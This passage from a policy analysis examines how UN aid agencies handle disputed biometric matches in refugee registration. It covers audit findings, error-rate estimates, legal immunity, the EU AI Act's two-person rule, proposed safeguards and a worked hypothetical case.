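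| Can the applicant appeal? | They can complain about how UNHCR handled their data | The template gives no right to appeal against the desk's decision |
| Is there a deadline? | None in the template or in the guidance on litigation desks | A family may have to return another day |
| Is there a fallback? | Yes, for failed captures and accepted refusals | Local offices choose the method |

The template gives some priority to families whose files the litigation desk keeps overnight, letting them go straight to the desk when they return. But it doesn't limit how many times they may have to come back.

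Requiring a person to make the decision does not guarantee a careful review. In a 2024 bulletin on data, the United Nations defined automated decision-making as a process "without review or intervention by a natural person". An official who reads "already registered" on a screen and sends the applicant home has at least formally intervened. Rules that restrict only fully automated decisions would therefore miss most cases of automation bias.

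### When another agency runs the desk

The World Food Programme (WFP) and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) also depend on UNHCR's records. UNHCR told Lepapa that both use BIMS and related tools to verify identity, for instance at food distributions, and that staff who have no role in changing proGres records get read-only access. This makes sense as protection against tampering, but if a WFP employee believes a refugee over the database, the employee probably can't correct the record and has to refer the refugee to UNHCR. The refugee then needs another way to collect food while WFP waits for UNHCR.

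The ICRC avoids some of these disputes because its 2019 biometrics policy puts aid recipients' biometrics on a card that they keep, instead of in a central database. A check against the card can't link its holder to a stranger's file in another country. However, the check can still fail to recognise the holder, and recipients can lose the card, whereas people who use an iris scan at a cash machine have no card to lose. Without a central register, the ICRC also can't use biometrics to find people who enrol twice. Janus, a design the ICRC helped develop, is meant to solve that problem.

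### What the auditors examined

The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, have repeatedly found weaknesses in UNHCR's registration systems, but their audits have focused on management, data quality and data protection. Their published findings do not show how often staff handled disputed matches correctly.

A year after UNHCR began introducing BIMS, OIOS's *Audit of the Biometric Identity Management System* (2016) concluded that the agency needed a stronger strategy for the global roll-out. UNHCR had already begun to enrol refugees, but its country offices needed more guidance and help in using the system, and the agency lacked operational guidelines on data protection. OIOS made six important recommendations and lists four as implemented.

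OIOS's *Evaluation of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2017) examined registration from 2012 to 2016. The evaluators interviewed 52 UNHCR staff, surveyed 167 registration workers in 75 country operations, and visited Jordan and Kenya. They found that registration was often essential for getting people aid and protection, which is one reason to have a reliable database. But resources had not kept up with demand, and in some operations this put refugees at greater risk of human rights violations.

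The evaluators also found that agreements between UNHCR and host governments were often outdated or vague about who did what. Still, 74% of the registration workers surveyed thought the division of tasks was clear. In Kenya, however, OIOS found the roles unclear both on paper and in practice. The unclear roles were a problem for correcting records, because a double-registered Kenyan needed either UNHCR or the government to accept responsibility for the entry.

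The evaluation judged effectiveness by whether UNHCR helped register people quickly and comprehensively and whether registration served its other goals. A wrongful refusal would not show up clearly under either measure. OIOS also complained that UNHCR's performance data were inconsistent or incomplete, which made it hard to compare countries or years. It recommended that UNHCR update its 2003 registration handbook and do more to put its data protection policy into practice.

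UNHCR's policy required a data protection impact assessment before it introduced new technology or transferred data to others. Such an assessment examines how processing people's data could affect them and what could reduce the harm. By April 2020, UNHCR still had no assessment for version 4 of proGres. The data of 6.9 million vulnerable people were involved, according to the UN financial report quoted by Lepapa.

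The November 2024 audit of proGres is more directly relevant to whether an official should trust the database over a person's testimony. According to the summary in OIOS's *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2025), country offices used the database inconsistently, and inaccurate, incomplete, inconsistent and invalid data increased the risk of errors and fraud. The auditors also found unauthorised changes to records and duplicate registrations in Kenya and the Central African Republic.

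An official who checks a disputed account against the database assumes that the record shows what someone told UNHCR at enrolment. If someone has since altered the record without permission, the applicant's memory may be the better evidence. The summary doesn't include how many records were affected or whether the changes were honest corrections, so it doesn't show that most entries are unreliable. But it does give officials in those countries a specific reason to check a record's history before they accuse someone of lying. The duplicates, by contrast, support the use of biometrics, since they show that UNHCR still has a problem for it to solve.

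OIOS's *Audit of the use of the Profile Global Registration System* (2024) made eight important recommendations. OIOS lists none of them as implemented, though its listings may lag behind the work. UNHCR accepted all the recommendations that OIOS issued in the year to June 2025, including these eight. Follow-up is often slow, and 42 of the 137 recommendations of all kinds that were open in June 2025 had passed their deadline.

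OIOS found in 2025 that UNHCR in Afghanistan was still using several temporary systems set up during emergencies instead of BIMS and the agency's other standard tools. The auditors thought this made errors more likely and data harder to check across systems. A doubtful result for someone who had returned from Pakistan might therefore be due to a gap between two databases.

The World Food Programme's (WFP) own auditors found major data-quality problems in SCOPE in 2021. In *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, Kimery (2026) reports that UN auditors questioned how WFP governs privacy and identity data. WFP was then preparing to renew its contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, without having settled how it could leave the arrangement. This mainly concerns who controls the data and bears on disputed matches only indirectly, because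 an agency that has not settled who is responsible for its identity data will find it harder to tell a recipient who can correct it.

OIOS is also losing capacity to investigate further. It cancelled three planned audits of high-risk areas at UNHCR in the year to June 2025, and its funded posts for auditing the agency are due to fall from 27 in 2022 to 18 in 2026.

### The missing error rates

None of the four agencies appears to publish its rates of false matches and false non-matches, or the share of matches that staff overturn. The closest figures come from a company, Accenture (2016), which reported on a four-week BIMS pilot in which 140 staff enrolled 16,849 refugees. The pilot produced 314 adjudication cases, about 1.9 for every 100 people, and 91% of them concerned children aged three or younger. About one person in five had to repeat some fingerprints, while iris scans needed one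 repeat for every seven people on average.

Only about 28 of the adjudication cases concerned anyone older than three. Accenture does not say how many of these were false matches, but 28 cases over four weeks is only one or two a working day. An office with that workload would have time to interview each person properly and telephone someone who knows the family.

The pilot says much less about the system's accuracy today. Suppose that every match led to an adjudication case and that all 28 were false. The 16,849 people form about 142 million pairs, so the false match rate could have been as high as

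28 ÷ 142 million = about 2 in 10 million comparisons.

UNHCR told Lepapa that BIMS now holds 15 million biometric records. At the maximum rate, each search of that many records would produce about three false matches. The true rate must be far lower, or the system would be unusable, but the pilot was too small to show how much lower.

UNHCR already collects some of the information needed for better figures. Its *Continuous registration and verification* recommends that offices check their registers every two years and report the inconsistencies and possible integrity problems they identify, resolve or refer. But the list of results to report does not separate system errors from clerks' mistakes and false statements, so an office could resolve 50 disputes in the applicants' favour without anyone at headquarters learning that the system had been wrong.

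### Why courts and regulators seldom help

A person wrongly refused by a government office can often go to court, as the double-registered Kenyans did, but someone refused by UNHCR or WFP usually can't. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN and its property from national legal proceedings unless the UN waives that protection. It also makes the UN's archives inviolable, so a national data protection authority can't normally demand to inspect a register or order a correction.

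Without this immunity, a government hostile to refugees could use its courts or regulator to seize their records. When Kenyan law enforcement agencies asked for proGres data in 2014, UNHCR was able to refuse. But the immunity also prevents judges from examining whether a refugee's file is wrong.

The convention requires the UN to provide some way of settling private-law disputes, such as those over contracts. It does not give aid recipients an independent tribunal for disputed fingerprint matches, so in practice their remedy is to complain to the agency itself.

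Sharing a database with a government may not solve the problem. Lepapa reports that John Burugu, the former refugee commissioner, said in November 2024 that Kenya processed the refugee data on behalf of another organisation and that the data were stored in Hungary. A Kenyan regulator could investigate what government staff did with a record, but it would have no obvious way to compel UNHCR to change a record that UNHCR controlled.

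## Proposed safeguards and the errors each would catch

Courts seldom have jurisdiction over a UN register, so the agency that runs the desk must provide most of the protection against a wrong match. The four errors are a false match, a correct match to a wrong record, a wrong inference from a correct record, and a false non-match. Most of the proposed safeguards address only one or two of them.

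*A Responsible Biometric Deployment Handbook* (2023), from the biometrics supplier Simprints, offers some of the most practical guidance. James Eaton-Lee wrote it with advice from a committee that included people from UNHCR, IrisGuard, Oxfam and The Engine Room. The handbook assumes that any system will wrongly accept or reject some people, even if only one in a thousand, so it advises agencies to plan for failures during enrolment, at later checks, at distributions, and afterwards when people complain. Simprints concedes that in 2023 the sector lacked enough robust practice to manage the risks defensibly, so the handbook is more useful for identifying what to plan for than for showing which safeguards work.

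### Checking whether it is the same person

The simplest safeguard against a false match is to keep a photograph and basic details with each biometric, so that a reviewer can see whose record the system has found. UNHCR's current system allows this. Simprints suggests that reviewers also use other documents, personal details or a fresh scan. The check takes minutes, and its main drawback is the privacy risk of named records. An agency could reduce that risk by letting reviewers open a photograph only when someone disputes a match.

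A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's mistakes, but only by judging independently. In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses someone only if both reviewers confirm the match. Each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and wrongly reject 10% of true ones.

| How the second reviewer works | False matches that end in refusal | True duplicates that get through |
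|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Always agrees with the first | 20% | 10% |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 12% | 15% |
| Judges independently | 4% | 19% |

An independent reviewer prevents four in five wrongful refusals but nearly doubles the number of duplicates that get through. A reviewer who always agrees adds the cost of a salary without changing either number.

To keep the second reviewer independent, an agency can send the two photographs to another office without names or the system's result. But a reviewer who sees only flagged cases still knows that the system matched every pair. The agency could mix in pairs that it knows show different people. This might double the number of comparisons, but it would also show how often each reviewer confirms a false match.

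Officials can also record their own judgement before they see the system's result. In face-matching experiments, this made people better at handling disagreements with the system but hardly improved their overall accuracy. Registration officials can't judge an iris, but they can write down the applicant's name, age, home village and any earlier registrations before running the search. The stored record then can't influence their questions, and they have an independent account to compare with it. Offices that search at reception would have to hold a short interview first. One extra minute for each of 10,000 applicants would take about 167 staff hours, while ten extra minutes for each of the 196 flags in the earlier illustration would take about 33.

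Showing a similarity score instead of "match" or "no match" would cost little, apart from training. Staff could then spot borderline results, including a false non-match that just missed the threshold. But an official can't interpret a score of 0.8 without knowing how often such scores are wrong. It would be more useful to tell the official, for example, that 12 of the last 100 flags with a similar score were false. To do this, an agency would have to record how its disputes end.

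### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on some biometric identifications until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" them (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended to July 2026). Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not require anyone to hide the system's answer from them, so they could all defer to it. It also does not help someone whom the scanner fails to recognise.

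The rule covers only remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat people as actively involved if they consciously present themselves to a sensor. In one example, police photograph a suspect in custody and search a database for the face. The search does not count as remote, even though the suspect is not free to leave. The rule would therefore almost certainly not cover a refugee who looks into an iris scanner at a registration desk, though this is an inference from examples about police stations, stadiums and metro gates.

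In one of the draft's examples, however, a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport and also searches a criminal database, and that search counts as remote identification. An aid agency that also ran recipients' scans through a police database might therefore come under the rule.

There is also an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so asylum offices are not automatically exempt. Ibsais (2025) argues that the Act's exemptions for border control may worsen discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers.

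The Act has a separate list of "high-risk" migration systems, which must meet stricter requirements. The European Commission's examples include live face recognition at border crossings and software that looks for discrepancies between an asylum seeker's current and earlier statements. The two-person rule does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are on this list. However, Article 14 requires every high-risk system to let the people overseeing it override its output and to help them stay aware of automation bias. The Afghan iris programme would have failed the override requirement because nobody could overturn a match.

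None of these requirements applies to these systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

Even then, the EU probably could not enforce the Act's rules against UN agencies. Veber (2024), in *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid*, argues that the immunities of WFP and similar organisations prevent enforcement even where the Act covers their work. The EU's Court of Justice might disagree, since it has sometimes put fundamental rights under EU law ahead of international obligations. Non-governmental organisations have no such immunity and are subject to national law. A European charity might therefore have to follow the Act, but the two-person rule would still not cover an ordinary registration scan.

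UN agencies can adopt a similar rule voluntarily. Veber recommends that they write strong safeguards into their own rules, and says European organisations can press them to do so by attaching conditions to the data they send. An agency that adopts such a rule should apply it to scans at a desk, because that is where its disputes arise.

### Aid while a dispute is open

A fallback protects people from the consequences of an error before anyone has found its cause. Simprints asks agencies to plan for manual review, re-enrolment and distribution without ID, so that nobody loses out when the system fails. It also asks whether relatives can safely act for vulnerable people. If the scanner can't read someone's fingers or eyes, a card or a trusted relative may be enough. If the system records someone as having already claimed, the fallback has to be provisional aid, meaning food or money the agency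 gives them until it decides.

Provisional aid will reach some people who are not entitled to it. Let p be the share of disputes in which the applicant turns out to be right. For every provisional ration that goes to someone entitled to it, the agency gives

(1 − p) ÷ p

rations to people who are not. If half of the disputes are justified, that is one ration. If one in ten is justified it is nine, and if one in a hundred is justified it is 99. An agency with very accurate flags may therefore find provisional aid expensive, while one with many false flags has little excuse for withholding it.

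The agency can limit the expense by deciding quickly. Feeding 98 people with unjustified claims for two weeks costs far less than feeding them for six months. Having to feed people until it decides would also give the agency a reason to avoid delays.

### Hearing people and correcting records

A hearing can catch errors that a comparison of photographs can't. An applicant may be able to explain that an uncle registered her as his daughter, or that he collected last month's ration for a neighbour. Witnesses can support such accounts, but given the limits of memory that EdalatNejad and colleagues describe, an elder is more reliable about where a family comes from than about whether one of its members collected food in March.

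Officials can test testimony without treating the applicant as a suspect. They can ask open questions before showing the file, and question witnesses separately. An applicant who correctly names the other people in an old household file has given strong evidence that the file is hers, even if its other details are wrong. Hearings take staff time and can favour people with well-connected witnesses, as in Kenya's vetting committees.

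If the record is wrong, the agency has to correct it everywhere. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty, gives people the right to have their personal data corrected or erased. International organisations may join the treaty, but according to Veber none had by 2024.

To correct every copy of a record, the agency needs a log of everyone it has sent the record to. It must tell each of them what was wrong and ask them to confirm that they have corrected their copy. It can't force a government to comply unless their agreement allows it, and a government that collected fingerprints itself holds a record that the agency never controlled. The agency should also note the old entry and why it changed, or an official who later finds an outdated copy may mistake the correction for a new lie. Because auditors have found unauthorised changes in proGres, a second person should approve each correction.

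Agencies should delete records that no longer serve a purpose, as Jacobsen and Steinacker argued about the Afghan iris database. Deletion prevents future harm, but it can destroy the evidence someone needs to prove they were wrongly refused, so an agency should settle open disputes before deleting anything.

### Testing accuracy, or doing without biometrics

Laboratory results may not hold for farm workers with worn fingers or older people scanned in bright sunlight. Simprints recommends adjusting the matching threshold to local conditions and to the people enrolled. It also recommends linking accuracy data to individual operators, so that those who take poor captures can get more training. An independent tester could also publish how often the system wrongly flags or fails to recognise people at a particular site.

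Such a test would need a large sample. If the true rate of false flags is r, the chance of searching for n unregistered people without getting a false flag is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, the tester needs about 300 people without a single false flag. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000, plus another 3,000 for each group that needs its own result, such as people over 60. The tester must also confirm by other means that these people were not registered. A large agency could do this, but a small charity probably could not.

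Test results help officials judge how far to trust a flag, though they can't protect someone from a particular false match. They also help the agency decide whether to change the threshold, buy different scanners or stop using scanners.

Not collecting biometrics removes both kinds of matching error. The Engine Room recommends that agencies keep questioning whether they need biometrics. Simprints, which sells the technology, also wants agencies to offer an alternative where possible and to reconsider any system that is no longer effective, safe and necessary. But paper files can still contain false nationalities, and staff can misread them.

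The case for going without biometrics depends largely on how many people claim twice. If fewer than one refugee in a thousand is registered twice, as a study in Ethiopia found, the direct loss might be about one ration in a thousand, though it could grow once people realised nobody was checking. Where checks save as much as the agencies estimated in Kenya, going without them might mean less food for others.

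Agencies can also collect biometrics but share less of the data. *xDup* (2026) proposes a way for aid organisations to find people who appear in more than one register while protecting the privacy of their records. This would limit how many copies of a record exist, but it would not show whether a match was correct, so the organisations would also need a common way of handling disputes. A 2024 briefing that *xDup* cites discusses how to standardise deduplication and adjudication in cash aid.

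The table compares the safeguards by the errors they address. "Limits harm" means that a safeguard protects the person without showing what went wrong.

| Safeguard | False match | Wrong record | Wrong inference | False non-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and details linked to the biometric | Catches most | Only obvious conflicts | No | Helps confirm a claimed record |
| Independent second reviewer | Catches many | No | No | Helps if there is a photograph |
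| Applicant's account recorded before the search | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Score instead of yes or no | Borderline cases | No | No | Borderline cases |
| Fallback and provisional aid | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm |
| Hearing with witnesses | Helps | Catches many | Catches many | Helps |
| Correction of all copies | Stops repeats | Repairs it once found | No | Stops repeats, if staff take new biometrics |
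| Independent accuracy test | Measures how common | No | No | Measures how common |
| No biometrics | Removes it | Other record errors remain | Remains | Removes it |
| EU two-person rule | Catches some | No | No | No |

### One disputed match from flag to decision

The following case is invented, as are its time limits. It shows how an agency could combine the safeguards into one procedure.

A 21-year-old woman arrives at a camp and asks to register. The clerk first writes down her name, age and home village, and her statement that she has never registered anywhere. The clerk then scans her thumbs, and a database search finds a match. The clerk's screen shows only an instruction to refer her for review. She has no food, so the clerk gives her a 14-day ration card and a receipt with a case number.

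A registration officer scans her again the same day. The old record contains only two thumbprints. One matches closely, and the other falls just below the threshold. If neither had matched, the officer would have recorded a false match and registered her immediately. Given the mixed result, the officer continues the review.

Two reviewers in another office separately compare her photograph with the one on file. They see the pair mixed in with others, including known mismatches. The photograph on file shows a nine-year-old girl. One reviewer thinks it is the same person, and the other can't tell. Under the procedure, staff may not refuse her unless both reviewers confirm the match, so the officer arranges a hearing. If both had found that the photographs showed different people, the officer would have registered her as a new applicant.

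On the fourth day, an official who took no part in the earlier steps asks her whom she lived with when she was nine. She names an aunt and two cousins, and all three appear in the old file. Although she had denied ever registering, her own testimony has confirmed the match, and the official decides that it is correct.

The official must still decide whether the record is right. It lists the woman as her aunt's daughter, with a different surname and nationality. The aunt explains by telephone that she took her niece to the camp during a drought and registered her as a daughter to get a larger ration. A school certificate supports the woman's account of her parents. The official decides to correct the record, and a second official approves the change.

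The official then checks whether she has already received the aid she is now asking for. The distribution log shows that the aunt's household last collected food 11 years ago, so the official decides that she is not claiming twice, reopens her old record under her own name and approves a regular ration. If the log had shown that she collected food at another camp last week, the official would have refused the second ration but kept her on the register.

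On the ninth day she receives a written decision that explains how to appeal to someone outside the registration office. The agency sends the correction to the government and WFP, which both hold copies, and asks them to confirm they have made it. If the agency had reached no decision by the fourteenth day, her ration card would have renewed automatically.

### Applying the safeguards to the known cases

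A photograph linked to each scan could have helped an Afghan returnee whom the system had matched with a stranger. A second reviewer alone would have made no difference, because both reviewers would have been looking at the same anonymous number. Storing a scan of each person's other eye would also have let UNHCR check matches without collecting names. If a match was false, the second eye would almost certainly not have matched, and staff could have paid the grant.

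Provisional aid is harder to apply to a single cash grant than to a monthly ration, because UNHCR would have had no later payments to withhold if a review went against the recipient. It could still have paid the transport money at once and the rest after the review.

None of the safeguards against false matches would have helped Amina Saida, a Kenyan citizen, because the match was correct. She needed someone to ask who had registered her at the age of two and to compare that entry with her parents' Kenyan cards. She also needed a correction that reached the government's own files.

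Correcting the refugee database is not always enough, as Adan Gure's long wait for an identity card shows. The remedy must therefore include a deadline for the decision that the wrong record blocked. A temporary identity card could have let people in his position work and travel while they waited, although a government worried about armed groups would probably resist giving one to someone it had not finished vetting.

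In Jordan, refugees whom the bank's scanner can't read mainly need another way to collect their money. If the machines record failed scans, UNHCR could offer these refugees a card after a set number of failures instead of asking for medical records. Testing each camera at different times of day would show which machines need shade or replacement, and would probably do so better than reviewing individual complaints.

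### Delay, cost and bribery

Every extra check delays someone, and most of the people flagged may be real duplicates. If staff ran the search for everyone but held hearings only when a conflict remained, the delay would fall mainly on disputed cases. Provisional aid would protect truthful people during that time, but it would also give others a reason to dispute a correct match. If people learned that denying any match brought two weeks of food, more of them would do it and the queue would grow. An agency could limit each person to one period of provisional aid per match, renewing it only if new evidence appeared or the agency had caused the delay.

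Adjudication need not take much staff time. In the BIMS pilot, spending an hour on each adjudication case involving anyone older than three would have taken about 28 hours over four weeks, in an operation with 140 staff. A larger register would produce more false matches, and emergencies leave less time to resolve them. Simprints notes that life-saving aid may have to arrive within hours or days, so agencies must prepare their procedures in advance. The Engine Room reports that donors have mostly not paid enough for the safety measures that should accompany biometrics. A donor could fund scanners only if the budget also covers reviewers and fallbacks.

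If officials can overrule a match, applicants can bribe them to do it. Applicants can also bribe witnesses or persuade relatives to lie. An agency can make this harder by assigning cases at random to reviewers in another office, recording the reason for every decision and auditing a sample. It should audit refusals as well as approvals, since an official can demand money from an entitled person by threatening to uphold a false match. Officials who collude could still get around these measures.

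Reviewers may also approve the database's matches without questioning them. Simprints warns that badly chosen targets, such as a number of registrations per day, can discourage staff from doing the job well. A reviewer with a quota of cases likewise has little reason to open a long inquiry. An agency can measure the problem by adding known false matches to reviewers' cases without telling them which ones are false. If reviewers confirm nearly all of these, the review is not protecting people from false matches.
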